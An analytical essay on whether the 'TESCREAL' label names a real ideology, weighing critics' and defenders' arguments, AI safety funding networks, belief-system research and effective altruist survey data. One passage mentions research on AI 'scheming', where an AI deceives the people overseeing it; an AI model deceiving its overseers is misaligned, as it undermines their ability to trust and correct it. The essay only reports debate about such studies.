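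Bankman-Fried is the obvious counterexample. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. One reader replied that Bankman-Fried, who had been among effective altruism's most respected figures, would probably not have committed the fraud if the movement had never existed. Others answered that he behaved like an ordinary fraudster, and that the illiquid investments he made near the end look like panic rather than a careful calculation of the greatest good.

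Torres's claim is more cautious than the one Brennan mostly attacks. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, published in Truthdig, Torres says that longtermism, "if taken literally", could be used to justify a wide range of extreme actions. Examples of longtermists who have behaved decently don't refute that, because the claim is about what the doctrine permits. But the claim also doesn't describe what longtermists believe they should do, since many of them refuse to take the doctrine literally.

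### Putting a view in bad company

Bentham's Bulldog argues that, whatever the seven movements believe, grouping a view with something terrible is not evidence against it, because a critic can do this to any view. For example, an opponent of democracy could invent "Demotism", defined as any ideology based on the rule of the people, include fascism and communism in it, and cite the deaths they caused as a reason to reject democracy. People use a similar tactic against moderate Muslims when they point to ISIS.

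Some opponents of the label have shown how easily its methods can be used against its supporters. *The Great Idolatry* answers TESCREAL with a mock-scholarly acronym for those supporters, "R9PRESENTATIONALism". *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric back to twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian postmillennialism (the belief that Christ will return after a long golden age), much as they trace transhumanism back to eugenicists.

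The argument refutes the inference that effective altruists must be dangerous because Musk is. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Torres criticising Luke Muehlhauser for having worked at an organisation with funding from Thiel. By that standard, a donation from Thiel would discredit the Red Cross. But the argument doesn't show that the seven movements are an arbitrary set. Nobody led democratic, fascist and communist movements at the same time, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky have been prominent in several of the seven. Whether a grouping is arbitrary depends on evidence of that kind, and Bentham's Bulldog, who admits to not knowing what roughly half of the seven movements are, is poorly placed to judge it.

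The most damaging evidence against the label in *Against TESCREALISM* is the case of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist whose main aim is to prevent extreme suffering, including in the far future. He thinks on the same timescale as the longtermists, but he strongly opposes both space colonisation and the creation of digital minds, and so rejects the vision of the future that, according to Torres, all TESCREALists share. Torres's 2023 definition by association would very probably include him, and so misdescribe him, while the stricter test excludes him. Other effective altruists who work on the risk of astronomical suffering share his priority, so the looser definition misdescribes a whole line of research that is quite close to the study of extinction.

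### People who say that the label doesn't fit them

On the podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*, Habryka responded to the acronym by saying, "I've never in my life met a Cosmist." He joked that he was apparently great friends with them and plotting with them to steer AI, and that after ten years in the field he could only suppose they were "very underground".

This is good evidence about the present. If cosmists were active in the AI safety world around Berkeley, the man who runs its best-known website and one of its main conference venues would have met some. It doesn't apply to the past, because Yudkowsky once hired Goertzel to work at the Singularity Institute. Torres also regards modern cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism apart from the underlying ethical theory. On that view, a person could hold cosmist beliefs without calling themselves a cosmist.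 Torres would still have to show that longtermists hope for what Goertzel hopes for, and some people who care about the far future, such as Tomasik, don't.

In the same conversation Habryka agreed that the label refers to something real. He said he had long been unsure what to call his own community, and usually settles for listing the rationalists, the effective altruists, AI safety and existential risk. His list omits transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, the four movements closest to what Torres calls the core. He objected to the word itself because he said its inventors meant it to smear people, and that adopting it would be like accepting the name "baby killers" from an enemy. That objection is about fairness, and a hostile name can still refer to the right people. Torres doesn't dispute the hostility, and says that they and Gebru coined the term for people they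 see as "deeply problematic".

A newer effective altruist from the Washington area, replying to Brennan, found the whole bundle "foreign" and said that it didn't match how the people they knew thought or behaved. Their testimony is evidence against applying the label to effective altruists in general. But they had very little contact with AI safety, so it is almost no evidence about the part of the movement that Torres writes about most.

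Denials are much less convincing about the leading figures, whose memberships are on public record. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement and founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel before he co-founded DeepMind. Bentham's Bulldog says that effective altruism goes back to MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and that none of them is a eugenicist. But Torres points out that Ord, one of the movement's two main founders, had already written an article with Bostrom defending transhumanism and taken a post at the Future of Humanity Institute before effective altruism existed.

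There is little evidence below that level, and Brennan says in a footnote that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

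## The case for a looser grouping

Brennan sees some use in the acronym and, like several other critics from inside the movements, accepts that Gebru and Torres noticed something real. Many people in the seven movements know one another and tend to argue from the same few premises. These connections fall far short of a single ideology, but they may still justify a shared name.

### Premises that opponents share

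Brennan's example is the quarrel between Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped indefinitely, and Andreessen, who blames people who delay AI for the deaths of the sick and hungry it could have saved. Yet Brennan finds four assumptions that both men make:

- human minds are not special or unique;
- the future will get very strange very quickly;
- AI is one of the most important technologies shaping that future;
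- intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

Brennan compares this with American politics. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about very little, but anyone explaining them to a medieval peasant would start with the premises they share: citizens choose their leaders by voting, people may criticise those leaders, and the same laws apply to everyone. Children learn these premises of liberal democracy in school, but people in Silicon Valley seldom hear their own premises stated, because they mostly talk to others who hold them. An outsider can read a lot of Yudkowsky or Andreessen without meeting the word "transhumanism", and Brennan thinks the acronym could help that reader see what both sides assume.

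In the analogy, the name describes the background of an argument and not each person taking part, since even a monarchist can argue about who will win the next election.

Brennan's four premises also differ in how much they reveal about the person who believes them. The first three are about how things are or will be, and someone could come to believe them just by watching AI improve. Only the last is about what should happen. It is the closest to the vision of the future that Torres attributes to the whole bundle, and the one that Tomasik, the effective altruist who opposes space colonisation, rejects.

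Another difficulty is that a premise shared by two opponents may be shared by almost everybody else. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, one by Andreessen, and one from DAIR, Gebru's own institute. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly control the development of superintelligence, Andreessen wants them to leave the industry alone, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a technology altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts treat the future of AI as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes.

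They read only one text for each camp, and the premise they say the camps share is so general that most political campaigners would probably accept it. But if Gebru's institute shares a premise with Yudkowsky and Andreessen, that premise can't be what makes someone a TESCREAList. The same test applies to each item on Brennan's list.

### Concessions from effective altruists

Some commenters on an effective altruist forum accept only part of the bundle. One said it was bad faith to call the label a conspiracy theory. This commenter considered cosmism "a stretch" but saw "very obvious links and overlaps" among transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians, rationalists and effective altruists, and said all of those names fitted both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Another wrote that TESCREAL was "definitely a real thing" and mostly a good one. Brennan also has doubts about including cosmism.

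Other commenters on the forum were less persuaded. One argued that niche ideas don't form a coherent whole just because "overlapping people" discuss them on the same few websites, especially when leading representatives disagree strongly and the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is. These are a few anonymous comments, so they can't show what most effective altruists think. The admissions of overlap are still some evidence, because they appeared on a forum whose members had good reason to deny it.

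### Family resemblance

Both kinds of commenter could be right about the facts, because a group can be coherent without a belief that all its members share. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point about games. Some are competitive, some take skill, and some involve money, but no single feature is common to all of them. People still use the word "game" without trouble, because each game resembles some of the others, as relatives do.

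Eco (1995), in *Ur-Fascism*, applied the idea to a political label. Suppose there are four groups, and letters stand for their features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| One | a, b, c |
| Two | b, c, d |
| Three | c, d, e |
| Four | d, e, f |

Each group shares two features with the next. The first and fourth groups share none, but people still see a likeness between them because an unbroken series of similar groups connects them. Eco called this "a sort of illusory transitivity".

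The seven movements can be lined up so that each shares some beliefs with the next. Transhumanists and singularitarians both hope that technology will carry people past their present limits. Singularitarians and many rationalists expect self-improving AI to decide the future, and rationalists and effective altruists both weigh outcomes by their probability. An artist who wants to redesign the human body and a donor comparing malaria charities are at opposite ends of this chain. They may have nothing distinctive in common, but the overlaps between them make it easy to see how both came to be on the same list.

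But a chain of shared features need not stop at seven ideologies. Effective altruists who favour randomised trials have that in common with development economists, and transhumanists who want better limbs have that in common with prosthetics engineers. Eco saw the word "fascist" stretched in the same way when American radicals applied it to policemen who disapproved of what they smoked. He still thought the word worth keeping and listed fascism's typical features, but he added that fascism could form around any one of them.

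Torres's stricter test, the belief that people ought to create posthuman species, does limit the group, but it abandons family resemblance by requiring one trait of every member. Defenders of a looser grouping need another way to decide who belongs, and the most promising is to look at who works with whom.

### The network around AI safety

The fullest study of this kind appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where its members meet and work: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

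Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. No one ever asks the student to sign up to a doctrine, though Ahmed and colleagues do think that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have become fused in this community.

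Ahmed and colleagues call effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk foundational to the field of AI safety, but they don't include transhumanism, extropianism or cosmism. They chose to study AI safety, so it's no surprise that they describe something smaller than the TESCREAL bundle. Still, this is the only part of the bundle for which anyone has documented a working network, and it leaves out the astronomers and volcanologists who also study extinction.

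Money is much of what holds this network together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, which created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for the main training programmes. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder too, so the publication was describing a network it belongs to.

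The network also has its own places to publish. Many alignment researchers post their results on LessWrong first, and some don't publish them anywhere else. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members. The moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in the usual places. A common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

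*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often researchers in AI safety collaborate with those in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased systems. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of those papers, linking any two who had written one together. In that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, more than chance would produce.

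This is good evidence of a divide, but both groups collaborated mostly among themselves. Safety researchers kept 73.5 per cent of their collaborations within their group, and ethics researchers kept 68.2 per cent. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both keyword lists in their papers, so the divide is probably less sharp than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and everything else outside the conferences, including the forum posts where the people closest to the seven movements do much of their writing. Co-authorship also measures collaboration, as they point out, so co-authors may not share beliefs about the future.

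Who belongs to the cluster depends on which ties one traces. Grants and jobs connect safety researchers with their funders, but mostly leave out Andreessen. Online conversation produces a different grouping. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many "hubs" in a wider culture of people who discuss runaway AI, and counts accelerationism as a nearby part of the same network.

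According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety researchers responded to complaints about their ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism by bringing in people who work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. They also disagree about which work is worth doing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided", and blames it partly on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

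### What the looser view gives up

If "TESCREAL" means only a cluster with some common premises, we can no longer use the label to predict what a person will do. After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traced the attacker's motives to the same "doomer" canon that had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack "unequivocally". People who took much the same ideas seriously have therefore tried to build AGI, campaigned peacefully against it and, in one case, thrown a petrol bomb.

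Shared hopes are also a poor guide to politics. A commenter on Brennan's article brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs run a society whose people routinely alter their genes and usually change sex at least once. Few writers have imagined a more thoroughly transhumanist utopia. Banks was a socialist, but Musk is one of his best-known admirers.

A loose cluster also cannot support the charge that all its members back the worst idea found in it. Suppose that feature *a* in Eco's table is the objectionable one. Group four is in the family, but only group one has *a*, and evidence that group four resembles group three does not show that group four has it. Gebru and Torres's charge of eugenics should be assessed with this in mind. The commenter who defended the overlaps said that *Superintelligence* had a whole chapter on genetic selection, and cited it as evidence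 of support for "liberal eugenics". Other readers replied that the book had only a section on biological enhancement, with a single paragraph on selective breeding, which Bostrom dismissed as slow and as facing major political and moral obstacles. They added that he was asking how superintelligence might come about, not whether anyone should bring it about that way. It is much easier still to misjudge the views of hundreds of people who may have done no more than read the book.

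Academic writers make the same leap. *Whose Safety?* refers to the AI safety community's "deep ties to eugenics". The paper describes that community as a set of researchers with common methods and overlapping funders, which is evidence that a network exists but not of what its members think about eugenics. The paper's only basis for the eugenics charge is the intellectual ancestry it takes from Gebru and Torres.

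Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a "fragmented discourse". But in their introduction they say that Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman, Bostrom and Ord all "stem from the Longtermist movement", and that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen is an accelerationist, so any influence he had would have worked against that agenda.

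Some criticisms survive because they concern how the group works, not what each member believes. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI deceives the people in charge of it. They complain that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of those papers, and that these authors, all from one close community that already expected AGI soon, could easily over-interpret what they saw. That could be true even if no author had ever thought about posthumans. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) starts from Ahmed and colleagues' findings about trust, reputation and close-knit networks, and proposes an ordinary remedy, in which safety researchers would have to publish their research materials and document their tests so that outsiders can check the results.

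## What would count as evidence of one ideology

The sides in this dispute agree on many facts, including that Yudkowsky was once an Extropian and that Bostrom has been prominent in several of the seven movements. They disagree about what such facts prove, largely because they mean different things by "one ideology". Their arguments involve four separate claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
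|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Later movements grew out of earlier ones | Records of people or texts that carried ideas from one movement to the next | A movement with its own founders and sources |
| Common membership | The same people belong to several movements | Membership lists, jobs, grants, conference records | Lists with few names in common |
| Common belief | People who hold one tenet tend to hold the others | Surveys in which one tenet predicts the rest | Surveys in which holders of one tenet are no likelier than their colleagues to hold the rest |
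| Common effect | The beliefs drive what the field does | People with the beliefs act differently from similar people without them | The same conduct where the beliefs are absent |

People often make two of these claims at once. The First Monday paper argues that the framework behind much of the pursuit of AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. That combines a claim about descent, that the framework came from eugenics, with a claim about effect, that the framework leads people to pursue AGI. A historian could prove the descent from letters and journals and still not know whether anyone builds AI because of the framework.

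Intellectual descent is also weak evidence of present belief, because people can combine the same idea with different politics at different times. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave the example of the American campaign against alcohol. In his day it seemed a natural cause for small-town Republicans, but some eighty years earlier its middle-class supporters had important alliances with the urban left, which they justified just as well from temperance doctrine.

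People who belong to a movement don't necessarily share its beliefs, either. One man whom Converse's team interviewed called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. But when asked, he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

A belief can have a common effect even if most participants don't share it. The Republican Party began in the 1850s as an abolitionist party and two years later won 46 per cent of the presidential vote outside the South, although the main anti-slavery society had enrolled only 3 or 4 per cent of adults there. Converse doubted that most of the new party's voters cared much about slavery. He cited a student who had searched old families' letters from the period in a small Ohio community and found no mention of abolition. Converse admitted that this evidence is circumstantial.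 But the party's abolitionism still shaped events, because political leaders in the North and South acted on it. Similarly, Gebru and Torres could be right about what started the AI race even if very few researchers hold the beliefs in the bundle.

### Seven tenets, two definitions

Take an invented field in which each researcher either holds or does not hold seven tenets, one from each movement. Each tenet has the support of 30 per cent of the field. Suppose also that the tenets are independent, so that knowing a person holds one tells you nothing about the others. The share of people who hold exactly *k* of the seven is then

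C(7, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(7−*k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tenets out of seven. For two tenets this is 21 × 0.09 × 0.168, or about 32 per cent. The last column of the table gives the opposite case, in which the tenets come only as a package.

| Tenets held | Ways to choose them | Share if independent | Share if a package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.24% | 70% |
| 1 | 7 | 24.71% | 0 |
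| 2 | 21 | 31.77% | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 22.69% | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 9.72% | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | 2.50% | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.36% | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02% | 30% |

Torres has defined a TESCREAList both as someone linked to more than one of the ideologies and as someone who endorses most or all of them. If holding a tenet counts as a link, about 67 per cent of the independent field meet the first definition, and the 13 per cent who hold four or more tenets also meet the second. Only about two people in 10,000 hold all seven. The 54 per cent who hold two or three tenets meet only the first definition.

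In the field where researchers hold the tenets as a package, both definitions pick out the same 30 per cent. The looser definition picks out more than twice as many TESCREALists in the field with no common ideology. So even a large number of researchers with links to more than one movement would not show that the movements form a single ideology.

Counting how many people accept each tenet cannot show whether the tenets form one ideology. If 30 per cent of researchers accept each of the seven tenets, the average researcher holds 2.1 of them, whether people accept each tenet independently or the same people accept all seven. But among people who hold one tenet, the share who hold any given other is 30 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

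Real groups will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the connection between beliefs may also run in only one direction. Nearly everyone who accepts an extreme tenet may also accept the milder ones, while most people accept only some of the milder ones. Converse counted this as a kind of coherence too. The "crazy train" that effective altruists talk about would fit this pattern if everyone met the stops in the same order. Brennan describes a messier pattern, in which some people accept the argument about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one, and others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. Even if everyone did follow the same order, a critic could infer the mild beliefs from the extreme ones but not the reverse.

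### The direction of an overlap

The people two groups share can make up most of one group and very little of the other. In an invented example, an early mailing list has 100 members, and 80 of them later join a new movement that grows to 10,000 people. Then 80 per cent of the list is in the movement, but only 0.8 per cent of the movement came from the list.

Most of the mailing list's members ended up in the movement, but they make up less than 1 per cent of it. Much of the evidence for the TESCREAL bundle similarly comes from following well-known Extropians or transhumanists into the institutions that study extinction. To describe the researchers, one has to start with them and ask how many came from, or still belong to, each movement.

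The 80 may still matter far more than their number suggests if they founded the movement's institutes, wrote its best-known books and decided who received grants. Converse warned that "the logic of numbers collides head on with the logic of power". The power of a few people can support a claim about common effect, but a claim about what researchers believe depends on how many of them believe it.

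### How political scientists measure a belief system

Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes that some form of "constraint" binds together. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. In his example, an American who opposes the expansion of Social Security is probably conservative and probably also opposes sharply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the likelihood that a person who changes one belief will have to change others to fit.

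He thought that little of this came from strict logic. Nobody can consistently want more government spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. He thought social influence mattered more. A few people work out a combination of ideas, and others receive it as a package and come to see its parts as naturally belonging together.

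Outsiders often guess wrongly about which beliefs go together. The Shakers loved labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine, though visitors who knew the Amish expected them to distrust machinery because both sects dressed plainly and lived apart.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives more weight than Converse did to coherence, the links between beliefs that come from their content and from what people know about causes. Two tenets may then go together because one is a reason for the other. Someone who thinks that AI will soon surpass people, and that it is a loss when possible people never exist, has reason to worry about extinction without having taken on an ideology from others. A correlation between these beliefs would therefore not show whether people hold them together because of a shared ideology or because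 some of the beliefs support others.

To measure static constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public. Both groups answered questions on seven issues, such as federal housing and economic aid to other countries. He calculated how closely the answers to each pair of questions were related, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Between pairs of domestic issues, the average was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, the candidates' average was 0.25, still slightly higher than the public's average for domestic issues alone.

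Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, tested Converse's idea across much of the world. They combined surveys of 1.14 million people and, for 83 countries, calculated the correlation between a person's social and economic views. In the United States it was +0.70, and it was much stronger among people interested in politics. In the median country it was −0.015, so a person's views on one subject were essentially no help in predicting their views on the other. It exceeded +0.1 in only 19 of the 83 countries. In Austria it was −0.47, meaning that social conservatives tended to lean left on economics.

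These figures provide a point of comparison for the TESCREAL dispute. People who call a set of beliefs coherent or incoherent seldom say what they are comparing it with. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a correlation of zero is typical worldwide.

A correlation near zero can also hide several coherent groups. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports another explanation of Converse's findings, that there are more kinds of belief system than he assumed. Longtermists who want to settle space care about the far future, but so do people like Tomasik, who opposes settling it because he fears it would lead to vast suffering. In a survey that mixed the two groups, concern for the far future might not predict support for space settlement, though both had thought carefully about it. Partly for reasons like this, according to *SimPol* (2026), researchers have moved from asking whether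 beliefs line up on one axis to studying them as networks, in which one person's beliefs also depend on other people's. This approach suits the looser view of the bundle, whose defenders expect many local links and no single core.

Rapoport (1978) objected that correlations like Converse's measure how consistent an electorate is as a whole. They do not show how any one person formed an opinion, or whether one of that person's opinions depends on another.

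### Leaders, members and public statements

Converse warned mainly against inferring followers' beliefs from their leaders'. He argued that political commentators mostly talk to one another and then generalise to everybody else. The columnist Joseph Alsop went door to door in West Virginia during the 1960 primaries and admitted that the gap between his political world and the residents' was far wider than he had expected. The same caution applies to both sides of the TESCREAL debate. Torres remembers a movement in which almost everyone wore a cryonics tag, and Habryka says he has never met a cosmist, but each is describing the people they happened to know.

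Torres has partly conceded the point about leaders, writing in Truthdig that "not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views found in the community", though the most influential figures often champion them. That supports a claim about who has power in the movements. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a country's party leaders are a poor guide even to how its public thinks. Across 80 countries, the distance between the parties had almost no relation to how strongly voters' opinions correlated with one another.

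Existential-risk researchers should have more tightly linked beliefs than a general electorate, because many of them read and argue about these ideas for a living. Converse reported an experiment in which William McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out the connections. A week later the same students gave more consistent answers, apparently because they had thought about the statements. But Converse also noted that people gather information according to their interests. An astronomer may know a great deal about asteroid orbits but not know which views on uploading minds usually go with which views on population ethics.

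What leaders and researchers say in public may differ from what they think. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint in a sample of political elites, meaning that changing their opinion on one issue did not shift their opinions on related issues, although elites' opinions do line up across issues. Their experiment suggested that this may be because people are more likely to scold elites for taking inconsistent positions. If so, some of the coherence in public statements comes from the wish to avoid criticism. Similar pressures could lead researchers to overstate or understate their agreement with an ideology. An applicant to a longtermist funder has a reason to sound like a longtermist, while an adviser to a government minister has a reason to avoid mentioning posthumans.

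### The test for a survey of researchers

Whether the label describes existential-risk researchers depends mainly on their common beliefs, so the best evidence would come from asking them. The sample would have to include people outside effective altruism and rationalism, such as volcanologists and epidemiologists. Each person would answer anonymously. The survey would ask several questions about each tenet, because errors in single survey questions once made public opinion look more chaotic than it was. The sample would also have to be fairly large, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that with 80 cases, researchers can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.31 or more.

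The analysis would have to examine each person's combination of answers and then compare groups. If half of a sample were effective altruists who held every tenet and half were astronomers who held none, the tenets would correlate perfectly across the whole sample, even though the TESCREAL label would be wrong for every astronomer.

The three positions predict different results. If Gebru and Torres are right, researchers who accept the ideas of one movement should be much more likely than their colleagues to accept those of each of the others, including transhumanism and cosmism. On the looser view, the links between beliefs should be strong for neighbouring movements such as singularitarianism and rationalism, and weak for more distant ones such as extropianism and effective altruism. If the critics are right, the links should be little stronger than those among other academics who debate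 the future.

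## What surveys show about effective altruists and rationalists

Two of the seven movements survey their own members. LessWrong readers have run a community census in most years since 2009, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism, surveys effective altruists every year or two. Neither survey can settle whether the label fits existential-risk researchers, because both sample members of a movement rather than people who study extinction specifically. But movement members and researchers overlap, and the surveys are a useful check on insiders' conflicting memories of what those around them believed.

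### Who answers

Rethink Priorities opened its newest full survey of effective altruists on 9 December 2024. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with the movement or had any contact with it, "however loosely", to take part through an open link that they could share. In total, 2,078 people took part, roughly 40 per cent fewer than in 2022, and about 1,850 of them answered the questions on causes.

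No list of effective altruists exists to draw a sample from, so nobody knows how well the survey's respondents represent the rest. The researchers who run the survey suspect that it misses many less engaged people. That may be because about 29 per cent of respondents in 2022 reached it through the movement's own forum and 21 per cent through 80,000 Hours, its careers charity.

The newest LessWrong census with published results dates from December 2024. Its organiser, who writes as Screwtape, had hoped for more than 1,000 responses and got 279 in 33 days. The census drew 558 people in 2023 and 3,083 in 2016. The few who still answer are unusually committed. About 41 per cent said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky on which the community was built. Screwtape opened another census in December 2025 and, in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*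 (2025), promised an analysis for late January. LessWrong's *Surveys* page still listed no results from that census in June 2026.

A third, much bigger survey covers readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with rationalists. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people took part. They are a rather poor approximation of the rationalist community, though Screwtape treats them as a reasonable one in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. Only 12.7 per cent identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, another 43.6 per cent said "sorta", and the rest said no.

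### Which causes effective altruists favour

Rethink Priorities asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, with five possible answers from none at all to "top priority". *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reported the results, and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* added some exact percentages. The animal welfare figure in the second column is what remains after subtracting the roughly 45 per cent who rated it lower.

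| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity (mainly pandemics) | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |

Climate change was at or near the top for 35 per cent of respondents, while 38 per cent wanted to give it little or nothing. Mental health came last, at 19 per cent.

Global poverty, the cause the movement started with, is still level with AI but has lost the clear lead it had in 2015. Ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen ever since the survey first included them, and no other cause's rating has risen since 2022.

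None of the causes on the list involves improving the human species or settling space. Respondents could write in others, and Moss and Schmiess, who analysed the 2020 wave, found anti-ageing research among the more common suggestions, along with better education, less inequality and the protection of democracy. Someone who thinks life extension is a good cause may not bother to write it in, so the write-in answers are only weak evidence that few effective altruists care about it.

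### Longtermism and the arithmetic behind it

Since 2022, Rethink Priorities has also asked people how strongly they agree or disagree with eight statements, five of which relate to the TESCREAL bundle.

| Statement, in short | Average response in 2024 |
|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting projects with a low chance of a large effect | Some agreement |
| I accept being roughly risk-neutral, even if I become likelier to achieve nothing | Neutral |
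| Effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good | Neutral, with two opposed camps |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | Mild disagreement |
| Effective altruists should mostly defer to mainstream experts | Mild disagreement |

The statement that effects on the long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good" is close to strong longtermism. The average response was neutral, but answers clustered on both sides, with fewer people in between, so effective altruism includes a large group of strong longtermists and a large group who reject the view. Some of those who reject it may still accept the milder version of longtermism. Average agreement fell by about a tenth of a point between 2022 and 2024.

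The statement about digital minds comes closest to the future that Torres attributes to the whole bundle. Answers to it peaked at "strongly disagree" and at the neutral midpoint. Agreeing with it would not show that a person hopes for such a future, because an effective altruist like Tomasik, who fears vast suffering among digital minds, could also think that those minds matter most.

Effective altruists are thus more willing to accept a style of reasoning than the picture of the future that critics associate with it. This gives some support to Gebru's view that the common thread is a wish to maximise a quantity, and rather less to an account that starts from a posthuman utopia. The support for Gebru is limited, because a person can be comfortable funding a vaccine project with a one-in-ten chance of success and still refuse to act on odds of one in a billion.

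Rethink Priorities also asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. On average they gave 36.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to near-term causes that help animals, and 10.0 per cent to everything else. (These averages add up to about 106, so they probably do not all come from the same respondents.) Answers varied widely, and for every group of causes a few respondents would give it everything and some would give it nothing.

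A separate survey by the company AE Studio found less support for longtermism. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that active effective altruists' answers to the questions about longtermism were spread fairly evenly, leaning slightly against it. Yet the same people predicted that the community would favour it. If they described their own views accurately, they misjudged their movement, which is a reason to be careful with anyone's recollection of what "everyone" in it thinks, whether that person supports or opposes the "TESCREAL" label.

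David Moss, who leads Rethink Priorities' survey work, replied that highly engaged members do favour longtermist causes. Part of the disagreement comes from the surveys asking different questions. AE Studio's respondents could call every cause "very promising", while a question about priorities pushes people to rank one cause above another.

### Is worry about AI a longtermist view?

One reader of the 2024 results doubted that support for work on AI risk had much to do with longtermism. The reader pointed out that many effective altruists expect trouble from AI within ten years, and that people can worry about that without considering those born a century from now. Brennan makes the same argument.

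Moss replied that people who rated AI higher gave the longtermist group of causes a share almost twice as large, and that people who agreed that the long-term future matters most were considerably more likely to prioritise AI.

The first finding is weaker evidence of longtermism than it seems, because the survey's full name for that group was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who fears that AI will kill their own children would put the money there too. The second finding is stronger evidence, since that statement mentions neither AI nor catastrophe. But about 70 per cent of respondents put AI at or near the top of their priorities, while opinion on the long-term future was evenly balanced, so many effective altruists must prioritise AI without believing that the far future matters most.

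### Highly engaged and less engaged members

Engagement predicts an effective altruist's priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or the year they joined. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate their own engagement on a five-point scale and counted the top two points as high engagement.

Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to these near-term causes. The highly engaged also rated AI risks, animal welfare and the growth of the movement higher, and climate change and global poverty lower.

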